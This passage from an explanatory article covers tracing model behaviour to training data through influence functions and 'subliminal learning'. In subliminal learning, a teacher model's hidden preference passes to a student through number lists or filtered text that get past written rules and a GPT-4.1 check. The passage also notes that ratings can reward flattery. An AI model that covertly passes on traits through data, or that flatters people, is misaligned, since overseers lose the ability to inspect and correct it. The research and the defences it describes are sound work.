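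Ranking the pairs this way cost about \$30 of computing, compared with \$320 for a method based on gradients and \$500 for asking a language model to judge each pair. Both alternatives were also less effective at reducing the behaviour. But checking a diagnosis requires repeating the full training stage, so the researchers investigated only one behaviour thoroughly. Only OpenAI could run such a check on ChatGPT.

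### Influence functions

The most direct way to measure what a single training example contributed is to train the model again without it. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) treats this retraining as the gold standard but says it takes too much computation for large networks. Testing every example in the last stage of OLMo 2's training this way would mean repeating that stage 378,341 times.

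Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let $z$ be a training example, $z'$ the output to be explained, $\mathcal{L}$ the penalty that training tries to reduce and $\theta^*$ the trained parameters. The form used by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, is

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^*, z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^*, z)$$

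The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ lists how much the penalty would change if each parameter increased slightly. If the gradients for $z$ and $z'$ point the same way, a training step that improves the model on $z$ also makes $z'$ more likely. The Hessian $H$ is a table of how each entry in the gradient changes when any parameter changes, averaged over the training data. Its inverse gives more weight to parameters that can change without raising the penalty much on the rest of the data.

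Take a network with only two parameters. The gradients are (1, 1) for the output and (2, 1) for the training example, and the Hessian has 4 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The influence is

$$\frac{1 \times 2}{4} + \frac{1 \times 1}{0.5} = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5$$

Most of the influence comes from the second parameter, which the rest of the data barely constrains. Without the Hessian, the sum would be 2 + 1 = 3, and the first parameter would seem to matter most.

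The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. Nvidia's 2016 steering network has 250,000 parameters, so its Hessian has 62.5 billion entries. The version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters would need about 49 billion billion, so nobody can compute the table, let alone invert it. The simplest approximation, GradSim, leaves the Hessian out and compares the gradients directly. TrackStar estimates it in blocks from the gradients, and K-FAC builds it from much smaller tables for each layer. The method also needs a gradient for every training example, which engineers have to store or compute again for each new question. *LoRIF* (2026) is designed to reduce this storage and computation.

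Even an exact calculation would rest on assumptions that large networks violate. The formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped penalty surface, but engineers usually stop earlier, and the surface is often flat or curves downward. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), the usual corrections change the score from a direct prediction of retraining without an example to an estimate of how the model responds when that example counts for more. Scores for single examples can also miss the effect of a group. If a thousand video clips all teach a car to roll through stop signs, removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

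Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the right examples get high scores. They trained one model on a full set of text and another on the same text without any sentence that contained a particular grammatical feature or supported a particular fact, to check that those sentences had taught the first model the feature or fact. The sentences with high scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the feature or fact itself. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which a document that supported the fact was among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

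An engineer could use influence functions to search millions of driving clips for those from which a car learned to move off when the neighbouring lane does. This would produce a ranked list of clips that may be responsible, but the engineer would still have to retrain the system without them to test whether they caused the behaviour.

### A preference passed on through numbers

These methods help an engineer to find suspicious examples, and the engineer then usually reads them. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which reading them would not help, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the experiment:

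1. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might answer 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers in the right format.
4. They train a student, a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
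5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model and did not find it between models that had started training from different parameters. Their mathematical explanation relies on the shared starting point. In a simplified version, the student has parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave it its preference. Their outputs for an input $x$ differ by about $J_x \Delta$, where $J_x$ lists how the output responds to each parameter. A training step of size $\eta$ that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's moves the student by $\eta J_x^\top J_x \Delta$. The overlap between this movement and $\Delta$ is

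$$\Delta \cdot \eta J_x^\top J_x \Delta = \eta \lVert J_x \Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Since this is never negative, imitating the teacher on any input, including lists of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it is. The student may still not move far enough, or in the part of $\Delta$ that concerns owls. The result also applies only loosely to a teacher that was given an instruction instead of a change of parameters.

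Later researchers have disagreed about when the effect occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a common shortcut that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent changes it can make to each layer. They found the strongest transfer at middle ranks and none when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student trained by a teacher that favoured wolves mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from its training and 12.9 per cent when it was empty, compared with 8.9 per cent before training.

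Feng and colleagues dispute the result about rank, because the best training step size differs from rank to rank. When they tuned the step size for each rank, the transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 lists from a teacher trained to prefer cats, a student with a rank-1 LoRA add-on named the cat 87 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for a student with all its parameters trained. But training all the parameters could also pass on the preference if the student received far more lists, so the effect is not limited to LoRA.

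Teacher and student also don't need to share a model as strictly as it first appeared. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the two had in common. They counted the runs in which a student favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did, and measured how much that preference had grown in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
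|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models therefore happens, but it is usually weak, and the strongest cases often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer from an OLMo teacher to students based on Qwen, another family of models. The students named the teacher's animal no more often than before training.

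### Why reading the data may not reveal the cause

In some of these experiments, the signal was in the statistics of the whole collection, not in any single list. Tang and colleagues counted how often the biased teacher produced each number, then generated new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. Someone comparing these frequencies with an unbiased model's might have noticed a difference, but would have had no reason to connect it with animals.

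Ordinary text can also carry a preference. In one variant, a teacher that favours the United Kingdom, for example, answers everyday questions, and a filter removes every answer that refers to the country. The student still acquires the preference. Feng and colleagues report later work in which people and language models could often detect subtle signs of it in the remaining answers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes eight new tasks in which the data passed both a set of written rules and a check by GPT-4.1, yet students still picked up the teacher's favourite animal in all eight. It also proposes a method, STIFLE, for detecting and preventing the transfer without making the student worse at its task.

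Other biases come from which examples people select or reward. A thumbs-up for a kind comment on someone's poem is reasonable. If 60 per cent of flattering answers get a thumbs-up and only 50 per cent of candid answers do, training on the ratings favours flattery, even though someone checking the ratings one by one would find no mistake.

As in the bracket experiment, the same data can also produce different habits. The lists that made one student name the cat 87 per cent of the time had almost no effect on another.

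The habit of mentioning goblins is much easier to trace than flattery because OpenAI could search its training data for "goblin". But OpenAI trains its models partly on text that its earlier models wrote, and deleting the answers that mention creatures leaves the rest of that text, which might still pass on the habit. The experiments on subliminal learning used simple preferences, mostly in small models, and nobody has shown that a fondness for goblins can spread this way. OpenAI could check by training one copy of a model on the filtered text and another on text from a model that never had the habit, then comparing how often each one mentions goblins.
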